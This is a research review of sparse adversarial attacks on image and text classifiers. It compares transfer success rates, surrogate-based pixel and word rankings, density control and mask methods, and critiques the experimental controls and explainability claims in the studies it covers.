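Density feedback control adjusts λ after every epoch, which is one pass through the training images. Let ρ_t be the mean density during epoch t and ρ* the desired density. The method computes the relative error e_t, updates a velocity v, and uses it to change λ:

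e_t = (ρ_t − ρ*) / ρ*

v_{t+1} = (1 − c)v_t + κe_t

λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + v_{t+1}).

The gain κ sets the size of each adjustment, and c determines how quickly earlier adjustments fade. With c = 1, only the latest error has an effect.

Suppose the desired density is 10%, c is 0.5, and λ and κ both start at 1. If the first density is 30%, the error is 2 and λ rises to 3. If the density then drops to 5%, the error is −0.5, but half of the old velocity remains, so λ still rises to 3.5. If the next epoch's density is 4%, the velocity turns negative and λ falls to 3.15. The generator can then use more pixels again.

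In Song and Jung's experiment, the density of GPG with feedback followed a similar course, falling to about 4% and then recovering. By epoch 11 it had reached 9.9%, and the success rate averaged 27.1% over all ten targets. At the same epoch, ordinary GPG had a success rate of 23.2% and perturbed 15.3% of the pixels. It then needed a larger λ to approach the desired density. The ordinary run finished with a success rate of 21.0% and 11.7% of the pixels perturbed, compared with 27.8% and 10.8% for the run with feedback.

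Song and Jung attribute the improvement to where the generator places pixels as λ falls. The training curves come from a single random seed for GPG, and the evaluation covers only one surrogate, one data set and one desired density. The method also needs some manual tuning. Song and Jung had to halve the initial λ for TSAA because the value they used for the other generators drove the density to zero.

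### A budget for each image

A mean density of 10% allows a generator to change 15% of one image and 5% of another. An attacker with a strict limit on every image can't average across images. Song and Jung therefore rescored the attacks, counting each as a success only if its own perturbation stayed within the budget. The table averages the results over all ten targets.

| Attack | At most 10% of pixels | At most 11% | At most 12% |
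|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 12.82% | 13.12% | 13.65% |
| Sparse-PGD, approximate gradient | 13.60% | 14.25% | 14.81% |
| TSAA | 6.41% | 8.94% | 11.41% |
| TSAA with feedback | 15.72% | 19.25% | 22.19% |
| GPG | 7.95% | 10.81% | 13.51% |
| GPG with feedback | 13.74% | 16.82% | 19.63% |

TSAA and GPG without feedback beat PGD₀ earlier on average density, but both fall behind it under every strict budget, mainly because over 60% of their perturbations exceed the 10% limit and count as failures even when they fool the target. About 17% of the TSAA perturbations within the limit succeed, a higher rate than PGD₀ achieves over all images.

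Setting the budget equal to the desired mean is a harsh test for a generator, because about half of the images will exceed it if the densities are spread fairly evenly around the mean. An attacker who knew the budget could train for a lower mean or remove the least useful pixels afterwards. Song and Jung suggest controlling an upper percentile of the densities instead of the mean, but leave this for later work.

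Feedback could raise the scores under a strict budget by bringing more images within the limit or by fooling targets more often on the same images. To separate the two effects, let b be 1 if a perturbation is within the budget and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if it fools the target and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the average of b·s. With subscript D for training with feedback and B for the baseline, the difference between the rates is the average of

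(b_D − b_B)(s_D + s_B)/2 + (s_D − s_B)(b_D + b_B)/2.

The first term covers changes in which images meet the budget, and the second covers changes in success. For TSAA at the 10% limit, the first term contributed 3.79 of the 9.31 percentage points gained, and the second contributed 5.52. For GPG, the two terms contributed 2.60 and 3.19 points, respectively. Feedback therefore did more than reduce the number of disqualified images.

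Under the 10% limit, however, GPG with feedback leads the better version of Sparse-PGD by only 0.14 percentage points. This gap is too small to rank them, especially since Song and Jung tested the generators on 50,000 images and the per-image attacks on a sample of 5,000. TSAA with feedback has a clearer lead of about two points.

### Much higher rates in another study

Lin and colleagues report far better transfer. Their attack starts from a dense perturbation and removes most of it. Examples made on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 99.1% of images, ResNet-101 on 63.3% and ResNet-152 on 55.1%. The next table shows their results with ResNet-101 as the surrogate.

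| Attack | ResNet-101 (surrogate) | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 99.9% | 89.9% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| EGS-TSSA | 91.5% | 62.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |
| Sparse-RS | 89.4% | 65.6% | 85.2% | 76.8% |
| Fast Minimum-Norm | 60.1% | 41.6% | 82.6% | 81.8% |
| GreedyFool | 9.4% | 8.4% | 11.4% | 13.4% |

Similar architectures account for some of the highest fooling rates. All four models are VGGs or ResNets, and the 99.1% and 89.9% rates are for pairs within one family. But adversarial examples made on ResNet-101 also fooled both VGG networks on more than 86% of images. In Song and Jung's tests, no attack made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on more than 45.13% of images.

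The size of the changes probably explains more. Lin and colleagues let each channel value change by as much as its distance to the nearer end of the valid range, which is at most half of the full range. Song and Jung allowed only 4%. Using ResNet-50 as surrogate and VGG-16 as target, He and colleagues tested TSAA with small and large changes. It succeeded on 39.48% of images when it made small changes to 10.52% of the pixels, but on 85.96% when it changed 0.59% of them without a magnitude limit. The second rate is close to the 87.6% of Lin and colleagues. The rates on DenseNet-161 were closer together, at 51.18% and 60.18%, so large changes seem especially effective against VGG-16.

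The Sparse-RS result suggests the same thing, because examples from this random search fooled VGG-16 almost as often as those of Lin and colleagues. Many large sparse perturbations may therefore fool VGG-16 even if the surrogate gives little information about which pixels are critical to it.

Another possible explanation is that the rates include images the targets had already misclassified. Lin and colleagues do not describe excluding such images, but their GreedyFool results show that these errors can't account for rates above 80%. GreedyFool fooled the four models on between 8.2% and 19.2% of images. If the study counted the same images for every attack, those rates would include any errors on unaltered images, so such errors could hardly exceed them.

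Lin and colleagues report that GreedyFool fooled its surrogate on only 19.2% of images with VGG-19 and 9.4% with ResNet-101, although the attack has full access to the surrogate and both He and colleagues and Song and Jung found that it succeeded on every image. Lin and colleagues' Fast Minimum-Norm results are also strange. That attack fooled its surrogate, ResNet-101, on 60.1% of images but the unseen VGG-16 on 82.6%. In their separate test of sparsity, it fooled VGG-16 on every image when it had white-box access. Differences in settings or image processing may have weakened these attacks, so the ranking of methods is unreliable.

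Lin and colleagues conclude that changing a few pixels is enough for high transferability, but they don't report how many pixels they changed to get these rates. Their average of 57 channel values comes from the sparsity test, which used only VGG-16. They show one image on which changing four values chosen with VGG-16 also fooled VGG-19, but one image isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

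Zhong and Liu also claim that Sparse-PGD's perturbations transfer, which seems to conflict with the low rates that Song and Jung measured. The magnitude limit matters here too, because Sparse-PGD normally lets the chosen pixels take any valid value, while Song and Jung allowed only faint changes. Their results show that the attack transfers poorly under that limit, but not how well it transfers with fewer pixels and larger changes.

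### Dense attacks transfer much further

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues also used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but its attacks could change every channel value by up to 16/255. The table lists four of these attacks alongside GPG with feedback, the sparse attack with the highest averages in Song and Jung's comparison.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, basic dense attack | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
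| MI-FGSM, with momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| GPG with feedback, sparse | 37.89% | 13.52% | 16.81% | 7.49% |

These comparisons are uneven. A dense perturbation at its limit is about five times as long in ℓ2 norm as one that changes a tenth of the pixels by 10/255. Wang and colleagues also count images that the target misclassified before the attack, and the two studies may have used different versions of the transformers. He and colleagues make a fairer comparison by holding the magnitude limit fixed, and the dense attacks still transferred far more often than TSAA at low density.

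Dense attacks can also overfit to the surrogate. For example, I-FGSM fools ViT on only 7.5% of images. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, gives a moderate improvement. MEF searches for a perturbation whose close neighbours also fool the surrogate, so its success doesn't depend on the perturbation's exact values. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the input. Both attacks work on one image at a time, so reducing overfitting to the surrogate doesn't require training a generator on many images.

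PGD₀ and Sparse-PGD, by contrast, follow the surrogate's gradient for the untransformed image, like I-FGSM. Their poor transfer may therefore be partly due to the search method rather than the small number of pixels they change. A sparse attack that averaged its gradients over transformed images might transfer better. However, shifting or resizing an image also moves its critical pixels, so the average could favour broad regions over exact positions.

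## Whether knowing the positions helps by itself

In the weak form of the transfer argument, the attacker takes only the positions from the surrogate and finds the values by querying the target. Testing this form requires comparing two attacks that differ only in the positions they use. The natural control is an equal number of random positions, because choosing them requires no surrogate.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem in attacks on text classifiers. New search methods often come with a new set of permitted changes. Unless researchers hold that set fixed, a higher success rate may be due to a less restrictive set rather than a better search.

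### A surrogate's ranking against a random order

*GreedyPixel* comes closest to a direct test. Its attack first computes the slope of the surrogate's margin with respect to every channel value, then sorts the pixels by the sum of the absolute slopes of their three channels, largest first. This step needs no queries to the target.

The attack then visits the pixels in that order. Each channel can go up or down by 4/255, which gives eight candidates for a colour pixel. The attack sends all eight to the target and keeps the one that lowers the target's margin most. If none lowers it, the pixel stays as it was. At eight queries per pixel, a budget of 20,000 queries covers 2,500 pixels, about 5% of a 224 × 224 photograph.

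The surrogate affects only the order in which the attack visits pixels, so replacing its ranking with a random order shows how much the ranking helps. The researchers made this comparison on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 as the target. They also ranked the pixels by the target's own gradient, which a black-box attacker couldn't do.

| Source of the ranking | Success rate | Average queries |
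|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 86.1% | 7,826 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| Swin | 59.2% | 13,242 |
| ResNet-18 | 57.6% | 13,563 |
| Random order | 54.9% | 14,149 |

Positions matter, since the target's own ranking raises the success rate by 31 percentage points over a random order. But the surrogates' rankings raise it by only 2.7 to 5.1 points, or 9% to 16% of that gain. They also save only 4% to 7% of the queries, compared with 45% for the target's ranking.

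With 1,000 images, each success rate could be off by about three points in either direction by chance. Using the same images for every ranking makes the comparison more precise, but it is hard to say by how much without image-by-image results. The advantage of the ResNet-18 ranking over a random order is therefore uncertain. However, all three surrogates beat the random order on both measures, so a small real benefit is likely.

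On CIFAR-10 the attack always succeeded, so the orderings differed only in how many queries they needed. A random order took 2,220 queries on average, the rankings from three surrogates took between 1,997 and 2,052, and the target's own ranking took 1,510. The surrogates' rankings saved 8% to 10% of the queries compared with a random order.

The choice of surrogate made little difference. ResNet-18's ranking helped least, even though the model belongs to the same family as the ImageNet target. ResNet-18 trailed ConvNeXt by only 2.4 points, so the order of the three surrogates may be due to chance.

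*GreedyPixel* also claims that adversarially trained surrogates give better rankings than ordinary ones. Its experiments used random orders as a stand-in for ordinary surrogates, so they don't show whether an ordinary surrogate would do better or worse than the three in the table.

### Size matters more than direction

The paper gives a theoretical argument for the surrogate's ranking. For a single pixel, it treats each model's slopes in the three channels as a vector and compares the directions of the two vectors. It argues that if the directions are similar, changing pixels with large slopes on the surrogate should also greatly reduce the target's margin.

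This argument asks for the wrong kind of similarity. The attack tries all eight combinations of up and down, so it finds the right direction even when the surrogate's slopes point the opposite way. To a first approximation, the best candidate for pixel p lowers the target's margin by

ε · Σ_c |g(p, c)|,

where g(p, c) is the target's slope for channel c. The surrogate's slopes don't appear in this formula. Its ranking is useful if pixels with large totals on the surrogate also tend to have large totals on the target, whatever the signs.

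A surrogate can match the target on the direction in which to change each pixel and still rank the pixels in the wrong order. Suppose pixel A has a total slope of 3 on the surrogate and 1 on the target, while pixel B has 1 and 3. Even if the directions matched for both pixels, the surrogate would rank A above B, when B has the larger slope on the target. Conversely, a surrogate whose slopes all had the right size but the wrong sign would give a perfect ranking.

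### Restarting the ranking or cutting it short

In the standard attack, a bad ranking only delays finding the useful pixels, because the search eventually reaches every pixel if the budget allows. The researchers also tried two stricter uses of the ranking on CIFAR-10. One recomputes the ranking at regular intervals and restarts from the top, and the other searches only the highest-ranked part of the image.

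| Use of the ranking | Surrogate's ranking | Target's own ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, no restarts | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Restart after every 500 pixels | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Restart after every 300 pixels | 91.6% | 99.7% |
| Restart after every 100 pixels | 40.0% | 97.4% |
| Top 50% of pixels only | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Top 30% of pixels only | 86.1% | 90.3% |
| Top 10% of pixels only | 29.9% | 50.3% |

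Frequent restarts hardly hurt the attack when the target supplies the ranking, but they ruin it when a surrogate does. This is probably because the target's gradient keeps identifying pixels that can still help the attack, while the surrogate's keeps leading back to pixels the search has already used up. Restarting after every 100 pixels gives a result close to that for the top 10% (about 102 pixels), which fits this explanation.

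Neither variant has a random control, but the effect of random restarts is easy to estimate. A budget of 20,000 queries allows 25 rounds of 100 pixels. If each round drew its pixels at random, the attack would try about 92% of the image's pixels. It would probably succeed far more than 40% of the time, so choosing pixels with the surrogate seems to work worse here than choosing them at random.

The comparison for the top 10% is less clear. Even attacks on the target's own best 102 pixels succeeded on only half of the images, because each channel could change by just 4/255. Attacks on a random tenth of the pixels might succeed less often than the surrogate's 29.9%, but the researchers did not test this.

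### A mask from the surrogate's features

EGS-TSSA also confines the attack to part of the image, using a mask that limits the TSAA generator to regions with features that are important to the surrogate. It computes the mask from the surrogate's feature maps, which are grids of internal values that show where a network has detected something.

At first sight, the mask seems to help. With ordinary training, it raised the average transfer success rate on Song and Jung's five convolutional targets from 25.23% to 29.24%. When they counted only perturbations that changed at most 10% of the pixels, it raised the average over all ten targets from 6.41% to 9.48%.

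Song and Jung split this gain into a density term and a success term, as they did for their density controller. Three images show how the split assigns credit:

- On the first image, both versions fool the target, but only the masked one stays within the budget. The whole gain counts towards density.
- On the second, both versions stay within the budget, but only the masked one fools the target. The whole gain counts towards success.
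- On the third, only the masked version stays within the budget, and only the masked version fools the target. Each term receives half.

The next table gives the result in percentage points for TSAA with ordinary training and for TSAA with the density controller.

| Effect of adding the mask | Total | Density | Success on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +3.07 | +2.14 | +0.93 |
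| With density control | −6.76 | −1.56 | −5.20 |

With ordinary training, about 70% of the gain comes from density. The masked generator kept 48.93% of its perturbations within the budget, compared with 37.40% for the unmasked one. An attacker can get that benefit without knowing the surrogate's features by training the generator to change fewer pixels.

Once the controller handles density, the mask lowers the success rate within the budget from 15.72% to 8.96%, mostly because the masked perturbations are less effective on the same images. On the convolutional targets, without a strict budget, the average falls from 40.83% to 29.54%, even though the masked perturbations cover slightly more pixels.

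The mask depends only on the original image and the surrogate, so it stays the same throughout training. When the controller relaxes the pressure to use few pixels, an unmasked generator can add pixels anywhere, but a masked one can add them only inside the regions already marked as important. Those regions may leave out positions that matter to the target, such as the black background around a handwritten 7.

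Song and Jung looked for such lost positions by measuring transfer before and after applying the mask. For this test, they also added back the pixels each generator had dropped in its latest training epoch.

| Generator | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| EGS-TSSA, ordinary training | 22.44% | 17.19% |
| EGS-TSSA, density control | 25.36% | 16.74% |

Some loss is expected because any mask removes pixels, but the mask also eliminates the improvement of about three points in transfer from density control. The useful changes must therefore have been largely outside the permitted regions.

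Song and Jung compare the mask with no mask, not with a random mask of the same size, so these results don't show that the surrogate's important regions are worse than random ones. They also rely on single training runs and started the unmasked generator with a lower sparsity penalty. Still, the evidence is strong that the mask's original gain is a poor measure of the value of the positions.

### Putting discarded pixels back

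Another experiment by Song and Jung does include a random control. During training, a generator keeps changing its mind about which pixels to use. The researchers compared the masks that GPG produced in consecutive epochs. They then tested three perturbations for each image:

- the current one;
- the current one plus all pixels that the generator had used in the previous epoch but since dropped;
- the current one plus an equal number of random pixels that it had used in neither epoch.

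The current generator supplied the values in all three cases. The second and third perturbations change the same number of pixels, so any difference between them can't come from the count. The table shows four of the measurements, averaged over the ten unseen targets.

| Training and epoch | Current success rate | Dropped pixels restored | Random pixels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, epoch 13 | 19.93% | +9.17 points | +1.57 points |
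| Ordinary, epoch 15 | 21.03% | +6.33 points | +0.90 points |
| Density control, epoch 9 | 23.61% | +0.30 points | −0.84 points |
| Density control, epoch 15 | 27.76% | +3.30 points | −0.49 points |

Restored pixels beat random ones in all 40 comparisons, which covered ten epochs in each of four runs, one ordinary and three with different controller settings. With density control, adding random pixels always lowered the success rate slightly, so changing more pixels doesn't automatically help. The generator learned its choices from a single surrogate, ResNet-50, yet they beat random ones against other models, which is the best evidence here that useful positions transfer between models.

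However, the experiment may exaggerate the effect of position. The generator had recently used the dropped pixels and may have learned good values for them, whereas it may never have used the random ones. GPG probably reduces this problem by training its values to resemble those of a dense attack, but may not eliminate it. The random pixels also came from positions the generator had rejected twice, so they were probably a little worse than a truly random sample.

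At epoch 13 of the ordinary run, the restored pixels made up 6.74% of the image, or about 3,400 pixels. An advantage averaged over that many positions doesn't mean that any particular handful of them would be critical to another model.

### Saliency maps and superpixels

A saliency map scores each part of an image by its importance to a model's decision. Many attacks use these maps on the assumption that important parts are the best ones to change. *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021), for example, treats it as obvious that some regions matter more to a network than others, and trains a generator to concentrate its changes in the regions that matter more.

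*CAMERAS* (2021) reports that confining a standard dense attack to the most salient pixels made the changes much harder to see without lowering the fooling rate. This shows that the salient region is large enough for the attack, but not that salience matters, because a random region of the same size might also be enough.

*SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) uses superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The attack hides random combinations of patches, sends the resulting images to the target, and gives each patch the average score that the target returns when the patch is visible. It then changes the highest-scoring patches first. Against Inception-v3, it succeeded on 99.6% of 1,000 images with an average of 72 queries, including those used for the ranking. The fastest of the five pixel-based attacks in the comparison needed 383 queries.

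That result is impressive, but it isn't evidence about surrogates, because the ranking comes from the target itself. The comparison also doesn't show how much the ranking helped. The attack changed whole patches and divided the perturbation among them in a new way, while the other attacks made different kinds of changes. Ho and colleagues did not test the same attack with its patches in random order.

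In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) used saliency maps from surrogate models in dense attacks with a perturbation limit of 10/255. One of the maps came from RISE, the random-masking method that *SPARC* adapts, and the others came from gradients.

RISE explained the models about as well as the plain gradient did. In one test, the researchers deleted pixels in each map's order of importance and measured the model's remaining confidence, so a lower score means the map found the important pixels sooner. On ResNet-18, RISE scored 13.3 and the plain gradient 15.7. But transfer attacks built from RISE's maps fooled ResNet-18 on only 21.5% of images, compared with 58.3% for those built from the gradient's.

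This is probably because RISE estimates how important each position is but, unlike a gradient, doesn't indicate whether to make it brighter or darker. Zhang and colleagues did not include a random map, so their results don't show how much the positions in the RISE map contributed.

### Word rankings from a substitute classifier

Attacks on text separate positions from values more cleanly. A typical attack on a text classifier first ranks the words of a sentence by importance, then replaces them one at a time with synonyms until the label changes. The ranking gives the positions, and the synonyms are the values.

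Attackers usually get the ranking from the target. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), for instance, the attack replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word. The importance of word i is

I_i = P(correct label | original text) − P(correct label | text without word i).

This takes about one query per word, which becomes expensive for long texts.

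*Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) instead learns the ranking from a substitute data set similar to the target's, such as restaurant reviews for an attack on a film-review classifier. It trains two networks together on this data. A selector picks a fixed number of words from each text, and a classifier tries to predict the label from those words alone. The method then discards the classifier and uses the selector's scores to rank the words of new texts. It still queries the target to choose the synonyms.

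The comparison is with TextFooler, an attack that ranks words by querying the target. The table shows four of the eight settings.

| Target and data | Average length | Queries, TextFooler | Queries, *Explain2Attack* | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, *Explain2Attack* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB film reviews | 215 words | 980.5 | 873.5 | 18.7 | 22 |
| WordCNN, IMDB film reviews | 215 words | 444 | 404.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
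| WordCNN, Amazon film reviews | 100 words | 378.7 | 349.4 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| BERT, short film reviews | 20 words | 181.6 | 184.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

The substitute's ranking saved queries in seven of the eight settings and left the target's accuracy after the attack almost unchanged, but the attack had to change more words in all eight. Hossam and colleagues count the lower number of queries per changed word as an advantage, although needing to change more words is a sign of a worse ranking.

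The reduction in queries seems to come entirely from skipping the ranking step. TextFooler uses roughly 215 queries to rank the words of an average IMDB review. *Explain2Attack* uses none, yet it needed only 107 fewer queries in total against BERT and about 40 fewer against WordCNN. Its search for synonyms therefore took an estimated 108 more queries than TextFooler's against BERT and 175 more against WordCNN. By the same calculation, its search was also longer in the other six settings.

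A random order would also avoid the ranking queries, so it is the most important control here, but Hossam and colleagues did not include it. Their results show that a substitute's ranking can replace the target's with a modest increase in the number of changed words, but not that it is better than a random order. For each target, they also report results from the best of the available substitute data sets, which an attacker might not be able to identify in advance.

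Part of the problem may be that the selector is trained to pick words that are enough to predict the label, while an attacker needs words whose replacement changes it. The selected words are therefore closer to an abductive explanation than to a contrastive one. In a review with ten words of praise, any two may be enough to predict "positive", but if an attacker replaces those two, the other eight may still be enough to predict it.

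Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021) followed up in *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* by training the selector to reproduce the target's outputs instead of the substitute data's labels. If the original weakness was a mismatch between the two models, this should have helped consistently. With the substitute texts, it reduced queries by 4% to 14% in three of four settings but raised them from 440 to 653 in the fourth. With 5,000 texts from the target's own test set, two settings improved by 3% to 5% and the other two got very slightly worse.

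These averages leave out the queries needed for training. Sending 5,000 texts to the target to save about 20 queries per attack reduces the total number of queries only after about 250 attacks. The follow-up compares the new selectors with the old one, but again not with a random order.

### When a location prior helps, and when it doesn't

A location prior helps most when the attacker can try only a small part of the image and the surrogate's large slopes fall in roughly the same places as the target's. In the *GreedyPixel* experiment on ImageNet, 20,000 queries covered only 5% of the pixels, but the ConvNeXt ranking raised the success rate by only five points, which suggests that the two models' large slopes only partly overlapped. Raising the budget to 50,000 queries helped much more, increasing the success rate with the same ranking from 60.0% to 89.2%.

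With enough queries, the prior no longer affects the success rate and only reduces the number of queries needed. At 400,000 queries, almost enough to visit every pixel once, the same attack succeeded on 99.9% of images. The prior also helps little when many sets of pixels work, as happens with the large changes that let Sparse-RS succeed from random starting positions. When *GreedyPixel* let pixels take extreme values, its attack on ResNet-50 needed an average of 980 queries. BruSLe, a black-box sparse attack without a surrogate, needed 913 and changed at most 50 pixels, although its success rate was slightly lower (98.0% versus 99.9%).

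A prior over positions doesn't help if all positions are equally important. Du, Fang and colleagues (2018) deliberately create nearly this situation in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*. Their attacker doesn't need to preserve a photograph and starts from a uniform grey image, whose pixels should matter about equally. The attack works out changes for one small region and repeats them across the image. It produced any chosen label on Inception-v3 with an average of 1,701 queries, without having to find out which pixels were critical.

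Prior knowledge of the positions misleads the attacker who searches only those positions or keeps returning to them. Restarts lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 40%, and the fixed mask of EGS-TSSA lowered TSAA's result by almost seven points after controlling for density.

Both experiments with random controls used faint changes and let the attack alter thousands of pixels. Neither tested attacks that make large changes to only a few pixels, where a prior could save the most queries.

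## What a sparse attack explains about a model

A surrogate's critical positions may help people understand the surrogate even if they are of little use against other models. Several developers of sparse attacks claim this benefit. Imtiaz and colleagues present SAIF as a way to find an image's most vulnerable pixels, Sadiku and colleagues use the word "explainable" in the title of their GSE paper, and Lin and colleagues present their attack as a way to understand how small changes mislead a network.

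The main argument for using attacks to explain a model is that each attack is an experiment on it. A saliency map estimates which parts of an image matter, but someone still has to test the estimate. A successful attack shows that changing particular elements changes the model's decision. This is evidence of cause and effect from the model itself rather than from a simplified stand-in. It doesn't matter how the attack chose the elements, because anyone can rerun the model on the changed input.

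A sparse attack also changes few enough values for a person to examine each one. In one example from Lin and colleagues, a dense attack changed 150,523 of a photograph's 150,528 channel values, while their sparse attack changed four. A person can check what the photograph shows at each of those four values, but can't learn much from a list of 150,523 changes.

The grey edge pixels that revealed which digits were computer-generated show how well a sparse attack can explain a model. A one-pixel change led Ignatiev and colleagues to a fault they could describe in words and confirm in the data. However, they used exact methods on a tree ensemble with small images. For large image classifiers, researchers have to rely on heuristic attacks, and they have mostly checked the explanations less rigorously.

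### Changed pixels and the object's location

Imtiaz and colleagues measured how well the changed elements matched the box that ImageNet's annotators had drawn around the object. If A is the set of changed elements and S is the set inside the box, the score is

|A ∩ S| / (|S| + |A \ S|),

where A \ S contains the changes outside the box. The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. On a ResNet-50, SAIF scored 0.126 in its untargeted version and 0.118 in its targeted version. SparseFool and TSAA each scored 0.006, and GreedyFool scored 0.001.

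These scores reflect how many elements an attack changed more than where those elements were. Suppose the box fills a third of a 224 × 224 photograph, or about 16,700 pixels.

| Changed pixels | Pixels inside the box | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100, all on the object | 100 | 0.006 |
| 2,000, all on the object | 2,000 | 0.120 |
| 7,500, scattered at random | 2,500 | 0.115 |

An attack that changes 100 pixels can't score above 0.006 here, even if it chooses the best possible pixels, while 7,500 random pixels score almost twenty times as much. The attacks competing with SAIF may therefore score low only because they changed fewer pixels.

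The number of changes in this test is also unclear, because the paper gives SAIF's budget as 200 in one place and 2,000 in another. With 200 changes, a score of 0.126 is possible only if the box covers at most about 1,600 pixels, or 3% of the photograph, which is small for an ImageNet object. With 2,000 changes, the box could cover up to 32%. SAIF may also have exceeded its budget, which limits the number of changed elements only approximately. A fairer measure would divide the share of changes inside the box by the box's share of the image, so that random changes would score 1 no matter how many there were.

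Even that measure would be flawed, because the box marks where people see the object, and the model may rely on other parts of the image. An attack that correctly exposed a classifier's reliance on pixels at the edge of the image, outside the box, would score badly.

In targeted attacks on animal photographs, Imtiaz and colleagues observed that SAIF mostly changed the face when the target label was another animal and the body when it was an inanimate object. This fits the finding of Hsieh and colleagues that the critical pixels in a handwritten 7 depend on the alternative digit. The observation about SAIF comes from looking at a few pictures, but researchers could test it by counting changed pixels on faces and bodies in many photographs.

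### Agreement with the model's gradients

Sadiku and colleagues compared GSE's changes with the gradients of the model under attack. They gave each element i the importance

(∂Z_t/∂x_i) · |∂Z_l/∂x_i|,

where Z_t is the model's score for the target label and Z_l is its score for the correct label. This resembles the formula that the saliency-map attack of 2015 uses to choose its pixels. They then selected the elements above some percentile of importance and calculated

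‖B ⊙ δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂,

where B is 1 for the selected elements and 0 for the rest. The result is close to 1 if most of the change falls on elements that the gradients mark as important.

Sadiku and colleagues tested 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet. GSE scored higher than the other attacks that change pixels in groups, particularly when the selection included only the most important elements. All the group attacks scored higher than PGD₀ and Sparse-RS, which change separate pixels. The researchers conclude that changing pixels in groups makes an attack more explainable.

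The comparison leaves out a chance level. If a perturbation is spread evenly over the image and B selects a fraction q of the elements, the score is √q, which is 0.71 when B selects half of the elements and 0.32 when it selects a tenth. A score of 0.6 could therefore be worse than chance or much better, depending on the percentile.

The measure is also partly circular, because an attack that follows the model's gradients will tend to change elements with large gradients and so score high. Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients and scores lower, but its changes also flip decisions. Attacks are attractive as explanations because they show that changing certain pixels changes the decision, and by that standard the pixels found by Sparse-RS are as well supported as those found by GSE.

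Agreement between two explanation methods can still be useful evidence if the methods work independently and the researchers compare the agreement with what chance would produce. Ignatiev and colleagues made this comparison between their critical pixels and those selected by SHAP. Neither set of pixels was known to be correct, but the two methods had computed them in different ways.

### Obscuring noise and leading noise

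Lin and colleagues consider what the changes do as well as where they are, and propose two kinds. "Obscuring noise" covers features of the true class so that the model no longer recognises it, and "leading noise" adds features of the wrong class.

Lin and colleagues' main example is a photograph of a candle that VGG-16 labels "toilet tissue" after the attack. They examined it with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that contribute to a chosen label, and with a sharper variant called Guided Grad-CAM. The maps highlighted the wick in the original photograph and an area shaped like toilet tissue in the altered one. They therefore classify the changes over the wick as obscuring noise and those within the tissue-shaped area as leading noise. In their second example, ResNet-50 misclassifies a canoe as a wing.

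Part of this account is true of every attack, since an attack can succeed only by lowering the correct class's score, raising another class's score or doing both. The new claim is that separate groups of pixels have these two effects. Heat maps of two images are weak evidence for this, especially since the maps come from another explanation method that may be wrong.

A direct test would apply each group of changes alone and record both scores. A small made-up classifier shows what the result could look like. It looks for stripes and for a red dot, each either present (1) or absent (0), and computes

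bee = 2 × stripes
fly = 1 + 3 × dot.

The original photograph has stripes and no dot.

| Image | "Bee" score | "Fly" score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | bee |
| Stripes erased | 0 | 1 | fly |
| Dot added | 2 | 4 | fly |
| Both changes | 0 | 4 | fly |

Erasing the stripes is purely obscuring because it lowers only the "bee" score, and adding the dot is purely leading because it raises only the "fly" score. The same test on the candle would take four runs of VGG-16. In a real network, each group would probably affect both scores, and the sizes of the two effects would show how clearly obscuring can be distinguished from leading.

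### From a changed decision to what the model relies on

The made-up classifier also shows how a true result can lead to a false explanation. Adding the dot is an attack of the smallest possible size, and a gradient attack would choose it first because the dot has the steeper slope. But the model classified the photograph as "bee" because of the stripes, not because of whatever was at the dot's position. The attack shows only that adding a dot there would have changed the label to "fly".

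If adding a dot changes a model's label, the model relied on the dot's absence in a contrastive sense, just as a digit classifier relies on the black pixels around a 7. But almost any part of a photograph has room for something that would change the label, so a list of such places is more informative about the wrong class than about the evidence for the right one.

Researchers can separate the two cases by keeping the attacked positions and varying the colours they put there. If the decision also changes when they fill the positions with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, the original content probably mattered. If it changes only with a few particular colours, the attack worked by adding something. The test is imperfect because no filling is neutral for every image. Hsieh and colleagues made the same objection to filling with black.

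Another objection is that many attacks can be equally small, so choosing the list of elements from one of them is arbitrary. Counting how often each element appears over repeated attacks helps, but researchers should use several attack methods, because one method's bias, such as GSE's towards neighbouring pixels, can affect all of its runs. If the lists still differ, researchers should conclude that each set of elements can change the decision and that none is the only explanation.

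### Unnatural images

Sparse attacks often write extreme colours into isolated pixels, which ordinary photographs rarely contain. Training does little to shape the model's response to such pixels, so that response may be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary images. Limiting the size of each change makes the image more natural, but the attack can then change thousands of channel values, as SAIF did, which is too many to examine one by one.

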